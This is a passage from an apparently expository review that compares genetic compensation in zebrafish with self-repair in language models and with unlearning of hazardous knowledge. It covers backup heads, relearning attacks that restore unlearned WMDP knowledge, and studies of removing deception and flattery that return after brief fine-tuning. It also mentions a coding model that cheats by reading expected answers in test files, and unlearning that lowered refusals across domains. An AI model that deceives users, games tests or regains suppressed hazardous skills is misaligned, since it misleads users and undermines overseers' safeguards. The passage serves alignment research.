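Geneticists also check a knockdown with a rescue, in which they restore the missing product. Buglo's group injected human slc25a46 mRNA into the edited fish, and significantly fewer of them had misshapen nerve fibers. Rossi's group rescued knockdown embryos with normal egfl7 mRNA. Their control, an injection of the mutant version of that mRNA, had no such effect, so the benefit did not come from the injection itself. The attempt to rescue language models with artificial aphasia did not pass such a control.

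A successful rescue can still mislead. Law and Sargent had reported defects in zebrafish after knocking down the gene pak4 with a morpholino, and controls such as RNA rescue had supported the result. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish* (2014), they reported that pak4 mutants were normal and fertile, and concluded that the morpholino had produced a false effect despite the controls. Compensation could also explain the normal mutants, but Rossi's experiment shows why a rescue is not conclusive. Emilin mRNA rescued embryos that had lost Egfl7 but no emilins, so supplying a product can repair a defect that its absence did not cause.

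*Consensus guidelines for the use and interpretation of angiogenesis assays* cites advice to use more than one morpholino against the same gene, attempt a rescue, and test a range of doses. Rossi and colleagues recommend doses too low to switch on p53 or to cause additional defects in a mutant that completely lacks the gene. Their test can therefore also be used to choose the dose. Researchers can raise the dose in these mutants until the morpholino begins to cause harm, and then stay below that level.

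### Permanent and temporary removal

Otchy's group trusted permanent lesions more than sudden silencing, reasoning that an animal that keeps a skill after losing a brain area cannot need information from that area. By the same reasoning, a geneticist would conclude from the first egfl7 mutant that the gene does nothing for blood vessels, although it does in normal fish.

The finches' HVC appears to have regained its normal activity, while in the fish, proteins from other genes compensated for the missing gene. In both cases the animals ended up looking normal, so their final condition does not show whether the missing part had a role.

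The timing of a removal can matter as much as its duration. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mice that lack the gene Sirt1 in every cell and have no obvious liver problems, while mice that lack it only in liver cells develop fatty livers. Both losses are permanent, but an embryo without the gene may set up compensation as it develops. Effects from other tissues might also explain the difference. Temporary removal doesn't always prevent compensation. Knocking down the gene for the protein HDAC-1 raises the amount of a related protein, HDAC-2, just as a knockout does.

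Neither permanent nor temporary removal can therefore serve as the standard for judging the other. When their results disagree, applying the temporary method to a subject that has already lost the part permanently can help show which result was misleading. In a language model, researchers could use unlearning to remove a skill, then ablate the component they believe supports it. If the ablation still changes the target behavior, either some of the skill remained or the component also does something else.

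## Language models that compensate for a deleted component

A language model can compensate for a deleted component within a single run, without further training, whereas the zebrafish in the previous section had days to compensate for a faulty gene. Researchers call the model's compensation self-repair.

### A running sum

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result to them, so each list is a running sum of the layers' contributions, called the residual stream. The attention heads and feed-forward layers from the aphasia experiments both add to this sum. Feed-forward layers are also called MLP layers, and each contains thousands of units called neurons. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum to a standard size (normalization) and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every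 possible next token. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

A component can influence a logit directly, because its output is part of the final sum from which the logit is computed, or indirectly, because later components take its output as input. Its direct effect is how much the logit would fall if we removed its output and held every other component's output fixed. An ablation measures its total effect, which is how much the logit falls when we remove the component and let the outputs of later components change as a result.

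Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If deleting the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model must have restored the other 0.3. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The result also depends on whether the researcher replaces the deleted output with zeros (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation) or its value on a different input (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. The choice can change a conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), sets of components found on one group of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that group than on others under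 resample ablation, but this advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while studying GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name into the output. The usual measure is the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted all three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight "backup" heads had raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Judged by the margin alone, the name movers would seem to account for only about a tenth of the model's preference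 for "Mary".

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain athlete plays, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. When they did this to layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. Together, these two responses made up for about 70% of the loss when the deleted layer was in the middle of the network.

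Kevin Wang's group had suspected that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath's group ruled this out as a general explanation because their model compensated despite being trained without dropout. They suggest that training may occasionally break components, which would favor networks with backups, but they call this conjecture.

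The two responses have different implications for what caused the output. For example, one component might add 5 to a logit and a later one subtract 5 in response. The total is 0, and it stays 0 when we delete the first component because the later one then has nothing to subtract. Alternatively, the later component might add nothing while the first is adding 5, but add 5 itself when the first is missing. The total is then 5 both before and after the deletion. Deleting the first component changes the total in neither case, even though it had been producing the whole output in the second case and its contribution had been cancelled in the first. The second case is preemption, as when Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's.

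Rushing and Nanda deleted single heads in a range of models running on ordinary text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they thought a single explanation unlikely. One of the two contributors they identified is a set of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, deleting the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

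The other contributor is normalization. Deleting a head usually makes the running sum smaller, so the model magnifies what is left. If S is the size of the sum before the deletion and S′ its size afterwards, and no later head or neuron responds, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

If the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is almost the same loss as in the first example, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation is especially prone to this problem. Zero-ablating one head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct contribution to that logit was positive.

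They also doubt that backup heads exist only to replace deleted ones. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes move names, and they begin to do so in the Mary and John task if they receive the input that the name movers normally get. Perhaps any of these heads will move the name if no earlier head has done so, and the backups differ only in coming later.

### Varying the dose

A deletion experiment compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the intervention to tell these apart. They conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the compensating components were already counteracting the deleted one before its deletion.

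The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a statement and answered "True" or "False". Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect that the statement's truth had on the answer.

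The dose, λ, measures how much of the core's normal signal is left. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it favors neither answer, and at −1 it has its value on the partner statement.

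For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2 for the true statement, more than a complete reversal, and +2 for the false one, twice the normal signal. Deleting this neuron would therefore push the model toward "False" in both cases. Mean ablation would do better here if the average were 2, but it can give an extreme dose when a pair's two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. Under resample ablation, the dose depends on which other input supplies the value.

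The researchers then measured how 81 later components responded. These were single neurons or narrower parts of a head's or layer's output. At each dose, they replaced the component's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, whose core they had shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction. The component's contribution, E, is how much of the margin for the correct answer this replacement removed. It is positive if the component supports the correct answer and negative if it opposes it. They propose that

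E(λ) = own + γλ.

γ is the part of the contribution that depends on the core, and "own" is the part that does not. A component with a negative γ is a "counterweight", and one with a positive γ is a "relay". The table lists two counterweights, with values from the paper's fits.

| Component | own | γ | E at dose 1 (normal) | E at dose 0 | E at dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron in Llama's layer 23 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
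| Part of an attention head in Mistral's layer 22 | +0.302 | −0.083 | +0.219 | +0.302 | +0.385 |

Removing the core's signal raises the Llama neuron's contribution by 0.032, from −0.047 to −0.015. According to the law, the contribution rises because the neuron stops subtracting that amount. A researcher who tried only that one dose might call the rise repair.

Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. A nonzero slope shows that a component responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. To test for linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each component's response at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, so the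 response is slightly curved. It levels off beyond a dose of −1.

A smooth response is evidence against a component staying inactive until some threshold and then switching on. However, each point is an average over several hundred pairs of statements, so the response could also look smooth if a component switched on at different doses for different statements. The weights are stronger evidence for a standing connection. Components whose input weights better matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

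The law also fits part of the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. Ahmad's group treated two name movers as the core and examined the ten heads that come after them in the known circuit. Seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and several were documented backups. The steepest slope for any head was −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Another head's response was curved, but it became almost straight when the researchers controlled the head with the steepest slope along with the core.

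This evidence is still narrow because it comes from one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and one circuit that earlier researchers had already mapped. The 81 components were candidates because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is not evidence about models in general. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses that the group checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping in a partner's value doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum as a deletion does.

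I also think "standing opposition" is a misleading description of some of the counterweights. The Mistral component in the table supports the correct answer in the intact model and supports it more when the core is weak, as one would expect of a backup. Judging by the fitted lines, at least eight of the 52 counterweights are like this. The law describes how such a component's support changes with the dose, but the component does more to help the damaged model than stop opposing the correct answer.

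Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, deleted the ten most important name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and divided the resulting 0.97 logits of repair into three parts. Heads known to suppress the copied name did so by 0.32 logits less, all other components together contributed 0.51 more than before, and normalization accounts for most of the remainder. The 0.51 may include reduced suppression that the researchers had not identified, so 0.32 is a minimum for the repair due to reduced suppression. Still, reduced suppression could explain all the repair only if a lot of it had gone unidentified.

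They also compared six Pythia models, which had trained on the same data in the same order. When the deleted heads had contributed 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million weights, restored about 0.55 and ended up slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, lost 0.38. One reason is that the small model's suppressing heads had been subtracting about 1.1 logits and could make up for the deletion by subtracting less, while the large model's had been subtracting only 0.2. The large model still had backup heads, since preventing the main ones from responding to a slightly larger deletion increased the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. These results come only from sentences like the one about Mary and John, but they are a reason not to assume that self-repair hides more of a deletion's effect in larger models.

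### Finding backups by deleting twice

A backup that does nothing in the intact model is hard to find, because deleting it has no more effect than deleting an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore delete the main components first. They then delete each candidate from both the damaged model and the intact one, and score it by how much more the output changes in the damaged model. A head whose deletion changes the output equally in both models scores zero, even if that change is large.

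They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, where the three name movers were the main components and the other 141 heads included the eight documented backups. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 76% when each head's importance was measured only after the first deletion. As a sham control, the researchers deleted other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage their deletion caused. The backups then ranked higher only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. So the method finds backups for these particular heads, rather than just heads that matter more in any damaged model.

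The group tested whether the high-scoring heads were responsible for the repair. They deleted the name movers and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal output, so that these heads could not respond. The margin dropped by a further 0.90. Doing the same to eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. The backups also responded more strongly when more name movers were deleted, which fits a graded response like the one Ahmad's group describes.

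The experiments in which animals lost two areas for rapid eye movements used the same logic, but in a model researchers can repeat the second deletion for every candidate. They still have to know the main components in advance. The evidence is also weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In twelve further tests on GPT-2 Small, a head's score usually correlated positively with how much repair it did, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by the method improved an incomplete circuit more than random heads did, but they beat the model's next most obvious candidates in only five of the eight.

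Deleting a component does not always reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the components that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then repeating the original search on what was left and finding no compact set of components that could do the same job. Either these models had no backup, or the compensation was spread too widely for a search for compact circuits to detect.

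### Compensation through retraining

Retraining can build something new in a model, whereas self-repair within a run can only use what the model already contains. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied small models trained to pick out the names of people, places and organizations in a text. They ranked each model's neurons by how distinctively they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the model on the same task again.

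In DistilBERT, the deletion reduced the overall score from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. After two passes through the training data, the score recovered to 0.915. The neurons that responded most to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but were now most common two layers earlier. Many of the neurons that took on this role had previously responded to related things. One that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also began responding to "Damascus" and "Maltese". This resembles genetic compensation by similar genes, although Lo's group cautions that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose.

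The deletion was not always selective. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. So the ranking did not pick out the neurons that this model most needed. The models also recovered through training on the same task that the deletion had damaged, which shows that they can quickly rebuild a skill, but not that the skill would come back during training on something else.

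A lost skill can also return in its original place. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) damaged GPT-2 Small by fine-tuning it on sentences like the one about Mary and John but with the wrong name at the end. The damage was concentrated in particular heads, and the name movers lost their ability to copy the right name. After a little training on correct sentences, the original mechanism re-formed in the original heads. Lo's group had deleted neurons, whereas Chhabra's had only changed the weights of existing heads. Unlearning also changes weights without deleting parts, so in this respect it is closer to Chhabra's experiment.

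Chhabra's group also fine-tuned an undamaged copy of the model on correct sentences, and some backup heads turned into name movers. One such head's contribution to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Training can therefore give a backup head a permanent role without any deletion.

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2 by repeatedly deleting the internal features that were most active on deceptive statements and then training the model on such statements again. After each of ten rounds, features that distinguished deceptive from true statements had returned. Some of the function had moved to features that Kapelko already counted as deleted. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 41.5 to 56.5. This is weak evidence about deception because Kapelko measured internal activity rather than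 lies, the retraining taught the model exactly what the deletion had removed, and the study did not test the effect of deleting random features.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compares deletion during a run with deletion during training. A model had learned an unwanted behavior from training examples that warned against it. Setting four related features to zero while the model ran left the behavior at 88%, but fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The paper attributes the difference to redundant circuits that compensated during the run. The four features may also have had little to do with the behavior, and the additional training may have removed it by other means.

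### Why unlearning invites rerouting

Unlearning usually combines its two goals, forgetting and retaining, into one quantity to minimize:

loss = (performance on the material to forget) + α × (errors on the material to retain).

The number α sets the weight of the second goal. The formula does not restrict which components produce the retained answers. Because components add their outputs to a running sum, the retained answers depend mainly on the total. If the total is too low, every component that adds to it receives about the same training signal, and any component that can supply the missing amount will reduce the errors.

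Suppose a behavior needs a total contribution of 4, with 3 coming from a skill we want to remove and 1 from another component. Training against the skill reduces its contribution to 0. If the training also uses examples of the behavior as material to retain, it pushes the other component's contribution from 1 to 4. The behavior then looks the same as before, and we might conclude that the skill had nothing to do with it, although the skill supplied three quarters of the total in the original model.

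Leaving the target behavior out of the retained material removes this direct pressure, but indirect pressure remains. The coding model that cheats by reading the expected answers in test files may also need to read those files for honest debugging. If the training preserves honest debugging, the model may develop another way to read them, which it can also use to cheat. This is more likely the more useful the skill is for other tasks.

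Gong's double deletion suggests a way to look for rerouting. Researchers could delete each component from the original model and from the retrained one, and compare how much each deletion changes the target behavior. A component that matters much more after retraining has probably taken on part of the lost skill's role. This method would miss rerouting through many components that each contribute a little, as may have happened with the models that represent whether something is alive.

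## Hazardous knowledge trained out of a model

In unlearning, researchers train a model against a skill directly instead of deleting a component that may support it. Developers use unlearning to meet privacy and copyright demands, and to make models less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. The usual test for weapons-related unlearning is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right.

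An alignment researcher who uses the same methods for an ablation needs more evidence than a low test score, because the training may have hidden the skill without removing it, and may also have changed other things in the model.

### Training against a skill

A language model learns by adjusting its weights to lower its loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on a forget set, a collection of examples of the unwanted skill. Most methods add a retain set to protect other skills. A method called gradient difference uses the two-part loss from the previous section in the form

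−L(forget) + α × L(retain),

where L is the average loss on each set. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, because −log p keeps growing as p approaches zero. Training can therefore go on pushing down answers that the model has already stopped giving, and damage other skills in the process.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this. It resembles DPO, the method that suppressed the type-hint model's remarks about testing, but has only rejected texts and no preferred ones. If r is the change in the log-probability of an unwanted answer since training began, the loss is

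−(2/β) × log σ(−βr).

At first r is 0, and NPO pushes the answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. The strength of the push is 2σ(βr), so it weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the push has about 4% of its initial strength when r reaches −40.

NPO does not specify what the model should answer instead. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, point out that the lost probability can move to other answers that were already likely. They used NPO to train a model to stop endorsing users' false beliefs, then checked 25 of the answers that still looked deceptive. In 20 of them, the model had dropped the false claim but still flattered the user.

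Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which the creators of WMDP introduced together with the questions, changes activations instead of answers. It minimizes

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖².

Here h is the model's activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push along it. On hazardous text, later layers receive a signal that has little to do with the content. On other text, the second term keeps the signal close to the original model's. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used RMU to reduce three models' accuracy on WMDP to about 30%, not far above guessing.

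In SCALPEL, Fu and colleagues leave the original weights alone and train a small adapter for each weight matrix. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, so it needs far fewer numbers than the matrix it modifies. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, an adapter of the size they used has 8,192 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the matrix. For each question, the loss is

log p(correct) − log p(wrong),

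plus penalties on large adapter weights and on any effect the adapters have on ordinary text. The aim is to close the gap, so that a model asked for the French for "hello" is as likely to answer "adios" as "bonjour".

As written, however, this loss keeps falling after the gap reaches zero. Minimizing it would make the wrong answer more likely than the right one, and a model that reliably ranks wrong answers above right ones still distinguishes between them. Minimizing the square of the gap would avoid this problem.

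SCALPEL targets ordinary skills, not hazardous knowledge. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on five tasks, including translation and the sentences about Mary and John, fell by 20 to 43 percentage points. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed close to 11.1, and average accuracy on a broad set of 24 tasks was 47% to 50%, compared with 50% before.

A more elaborate method, LOCUS, first identifies the components that help the model answer hazardous questions. To find them, Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swap activations each way between the two. LOCUS then weakens the directions in those components' inputs that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones, leaving out any overlap with directions that ordinary tasks use. Finally, it trains the model briefly against the forget set, changing about 1% of the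 weights in the chosen components.

At each step of this training, LOCUS also removes the part of the weight change that would most affect ordinary tasks. For example, suppose the step that best removes the skill would change one weight by 3 and another by 4, and only the first affects ordinary performance. LOCUS would leave the first weight unchanged and change the second by 4. This protects ordinary performance only approximately, because a weight that doesn't affect it at first may begin to as other weights change.

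### Is the skill gone?

LOCUS reduced Qwen3-8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing, even before any attempt to restore the rest. A behavior that needs only a little of the knowledge might therefore remain.

The score the model should have after unlearning is not obvious. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the right standard is a retrain reference, a model trained from scratch without the material to be forgotten. Unlearning has succeeded if the altered model is close enough to this reference, by some stated measure of distance. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between the ranges of models that unlearning and retraining tend to produce.

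By this standard, the lowest score isn't always the best. A model that never saw F may still answer some questions about it, because the same facts appear elsewhere in D or because the model can work them out. A model that refuses every such question, or scores below chance, would differ from the reference too.

It is also not enough for the model to fail to answer questions from F. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove that reasoning. The model might stop reproducing it but still be better at mathematics than a model trained without it, which would mean that its influence remains. In a capability ablation, the researcher likewise wants to remove the skill and not just the answers to one set of questions.

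Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for work that aims to match a model retrained without the unwanted data. They count WMDP as a test of suppressed capability because it does not define a set of training data to delete. Researchers who cannot afford to retrain a large model for every experiment can, they say, use a stated substitute, such as a smaller model or a checkpoint saved before the material entered training, or else call their aim something different. Many alignment researchers will have to use a different term, since nobody can list all the data that taught a model a broad skill such as planning. For narrower knowledge, developers can filter the data and train a new model, as the next section describes.

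Without such a reference, the main evidence comes from relearning tests, in which researchers briefly train the unlearned model on related material and measure how quickly the skill returns. Ideally, they test it on facts that were not in the new training material and can't be inferred from it, since otherwise the model may have just learned the answers. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used this design in 2024 and recovered facts that unlearning had supposedly removed. Tang and Khanna cite that work among several studies in which lost knowledge returned after training on a few related, or even unrelated, examples.

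Newer methods slow the recovery. Das and Roy fine-tuned unlearned models on 100 biology examples. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B and how much of its general performance remained after unlearning but before this fine-tuning.

| Unlearning method | Biology accuracy after unlearning | After 25 steps of relearning | After 100 steps | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | not tested | not tested | 100% |
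| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 87.4% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 58.2% | 64.1% | 91.2% |
| Changing internal representations | 42.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% | 95.8% |

After 25 steps, the model had regained 85% of what it lost to gradient ascent but only 25% of what it lost to LOCUS. After 100 steps, it had regained 99% and 76%, respectively. Much of the knowledge had probably survived in all four cases, because a hundred examples could hardly teach a model that much biology from scratch.

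Das and Roy also trained linear probes to find the right answers in the model's activations. After LOCUS, the probes were right only about 31.5% of the time in the layers it changed most, compared with 67% to 68% after two of the other methods. From the probe results alone, LOCUS would seem to have removed nearly all the knowledge. The relearning results show that knowledge can be hard to read from a model's activations and still be easy to restore.

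Still, these curves have no baseline. To judge whether the model relearned the material too fast, one would have to give the same 100 examples to a model that had never learned it. Das and Roy used full retraining only to compare running times, so their results can rank the methods but cannot show how close LOCUS came to removing the knowledge.

Tang and Khanna came closer to such a control in their experiments on deception. Their two models, each with 32 billion parameters, often affirmed a user's false belief when instructed to please the user. Tang and Khanna trained the models to answer under this pressure as they would without it. On held-out questions, the share of answers that an automatic check flagged as deceptive fell from 71% to 1% in one model and from 63% to 5% in the other. Ten steps of training on deceptive answers then raised these rates to 65% and 83%.

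They then gave the same ten examples to the original models. On questions those models had answered honestly, the examples produced deception only 44% and 31% of the time. Deception therefore returned to the retrained models more readily than it spread in the original ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions an original model answers honestly are the ones on which it resists pressure best. The original models also had a habit of deceiving already, so the comparison doesn't measure how long a model would take to learn deception from nothing.

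The content of the new training mattered too. A hundred training steps on a model's own honest answers to related questions left deception at about 2% in one model and 6% in the other. A relearning test that used only those answers would have made the removal look much more durable than it was.

Distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs (usually the probabilities it gives to each possible next token), can make unlearning last longer. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares two models trained to match the outputs of an oracle, a model that never learned the unwanted skill. This training did not make an ordinary model resistant to relearning the skill, but it did make a new model with random initial weights resistant. The comparison is the clearest evidence that matching the oracle's outputs is not enough, because how easily a skill returns also depends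 on the starting weights.

Developers don't usually have an oracle, so the experimenters also applied one of three unlearning methods, including gradient difference and RMU, to an existing model and distilled the result into a new one. The new models relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, although the benefit was smaller for RMU on arithmetic. A plausible reason is that the new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that no longer affects those outputs. The drawback for an ablation experiment is that the distilled model may behave differently because distillation failed to copy something unrelated to the skill.

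Fast recovery shows that the skill was hidden rather than absent, but not that the model was using the hidden skill when researchers tested its behavior. Suppose a model stops deceiving its users after it loses access to some knowledge. Even if the knowledge comes back after ten training steps, the model may still have needed access to it to deceive them. If the model had gone on deceiving them, fast recovery would leave open whether the knowledge was still contributing. Slow recovery does not prove that the skill was absent either, since a different training set or a higher learning rate might restore it faster. Tang and Khanna strengthened one version of their training against a simulated ten-step attack, and it held against that attack, but tripling the simulated learning rate restored most of the deception in one model and deception on about half of the questions in the other.

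### What else changed?

Das and Roy tested selectivity by making three copies of each model and removing a different kind of hazardous knowledge from each. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Knowledge removed | Biology accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy | Chemistry accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| Biology | 37.8% | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 64.1% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
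| Chemistry | 64.3% | 61.0% | 38.9% |

This is a crossed double dissociation, which the experiments on artificial aphasia lacked. The copies therefore can't differ only in how much of one shared resource they have lost.

This does not show that the original model kept the three subjects in separate places. The training was designed to separate them, and it could have done so by teaching the model to answer badly whenever a question looks like biology. Fine-tuning can confine a loss of ability to certain prompts. In one experiment, training a model with two labels in its instructions, one for each of two writing styles, made it worse at mathematics under one label but not under the other. If unlearning works like this, a model might do badly on biology questions but still use its knowledge of biology in a task that doesn't look like biology.

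General benchmarks can miss serious side effects. Tang and Khanna's first successful method trained two models on answers they had given when nobody was pressuring them. Their scores on a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test barely changed, but the models also learned to ignore their instructions more broadly. Before training, they kept 27 and 28 of 30 secrets, such as a surprise party. Afterwards, each kept only 2. Compliance with harmless instructions also fell, from 94% to 75% in one model and from 82% to 55% in the other. The benchmarks couldn't detect this change because they don't include such instructions.

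Tang and Khanna largely fixed this by changing the training answers and the retain set. The new answers began by acknowledging the pressure and declining to give in to it, and the retain set included harmless instructions and secrets. The models then kept 28 and 25 secrets and deceived about as little as before. A retain set protects what is in it, so one that contains only general knowledge can't be expected to preserve other kinds of behavior.

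Training can also change behavior in domains it did not target. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to make two models refuse fewer requests in one domain and measured refusals in six others. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused in five of the seven domains.

| Domain of the requests | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity targeted | Mistral, safety targeted | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity targeted | Qwen, safety targeted |
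|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 42 | 42 | 33 |

Targeting safety reduced Mistral's refusals of cybersecurity requests almost as much as targeting cybersecurity did, and more than halved its refusals of biased requests. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell by only about one point. Some of this spillover is unsurprising because the domains overlap and "safety" is particularly broad. Ordinary fine-tuning for the same purpose had similar effects, so the spillover is not specific to unlearning.

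The drop from 96.5% to 39.5% in Mistral does not show that the model refuses biased requests because it refuses unsafe ones. Both kinds of refusal may depend on a general tendency to refuse, which the training weakened. In that case, neither kind would cause the other.

Mushtaq and colleagues found some evidence of shared machinery in an early layer of Mistral, where the representation of safety overlapped with those of all the other domains and the representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with that of safety. This pattern matches the spillover, but they did not change the overlap to see whether the spillover changed with it. Adding examples from the affected domains to the retained material returned Mistral's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests to its original level, but raised its refusal rate for biased requests only to 56.5%.

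A researcher can't write a test for every possible side effect. Kassem and colleagues therefore developed MNEME, which looks for changes inside the model before anyone has decided what to test. It works in four steps:

1. Run the same ordinary text through the original and the altered model and record the activations at one layer. Kassem's group used about 200 million tokens.
2. Train a small network, called a crosscoder, to rebuild both sets of activations from a shared list of about 100,000 features. Only about 100 features can be active at a time, which encourages each to stand for something specific.
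3. Compare how strongly each feature contributes to the two models' activations. A feature that contributes much less to the altered model's activations has probably been suppressed.
4. Have a language model describe the text that activates each changed feature, and sort the descriptions into topics.

After RMU had removed hazardous knowledge from three models, Kassem and colleagues used these topics to predict which MMLU subjects the models would do worse on. The predictions were right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 47% for random choices. The method needs no access to the unlearning data. But the test covered only exam subjects, which are easy to match to topics, and not behaviors such as keeping secrets. A feature list from one layer might not show that a model has stopped attending to its instructions.

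Side effects also vary between model families. Fafuła (2026) found in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* that the same edit for removing refusals lowered a Gemma model's average stated confidence by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised a Qwen model's by 0.109. The intended effects vary as well. When Fu and colleagues used SCALPEL to remove common-sense reasoning from six models, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points in one and 38 in another. Researchers therefore have to check a method's selectivity in each model they use it on.

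### Training as a source of damage

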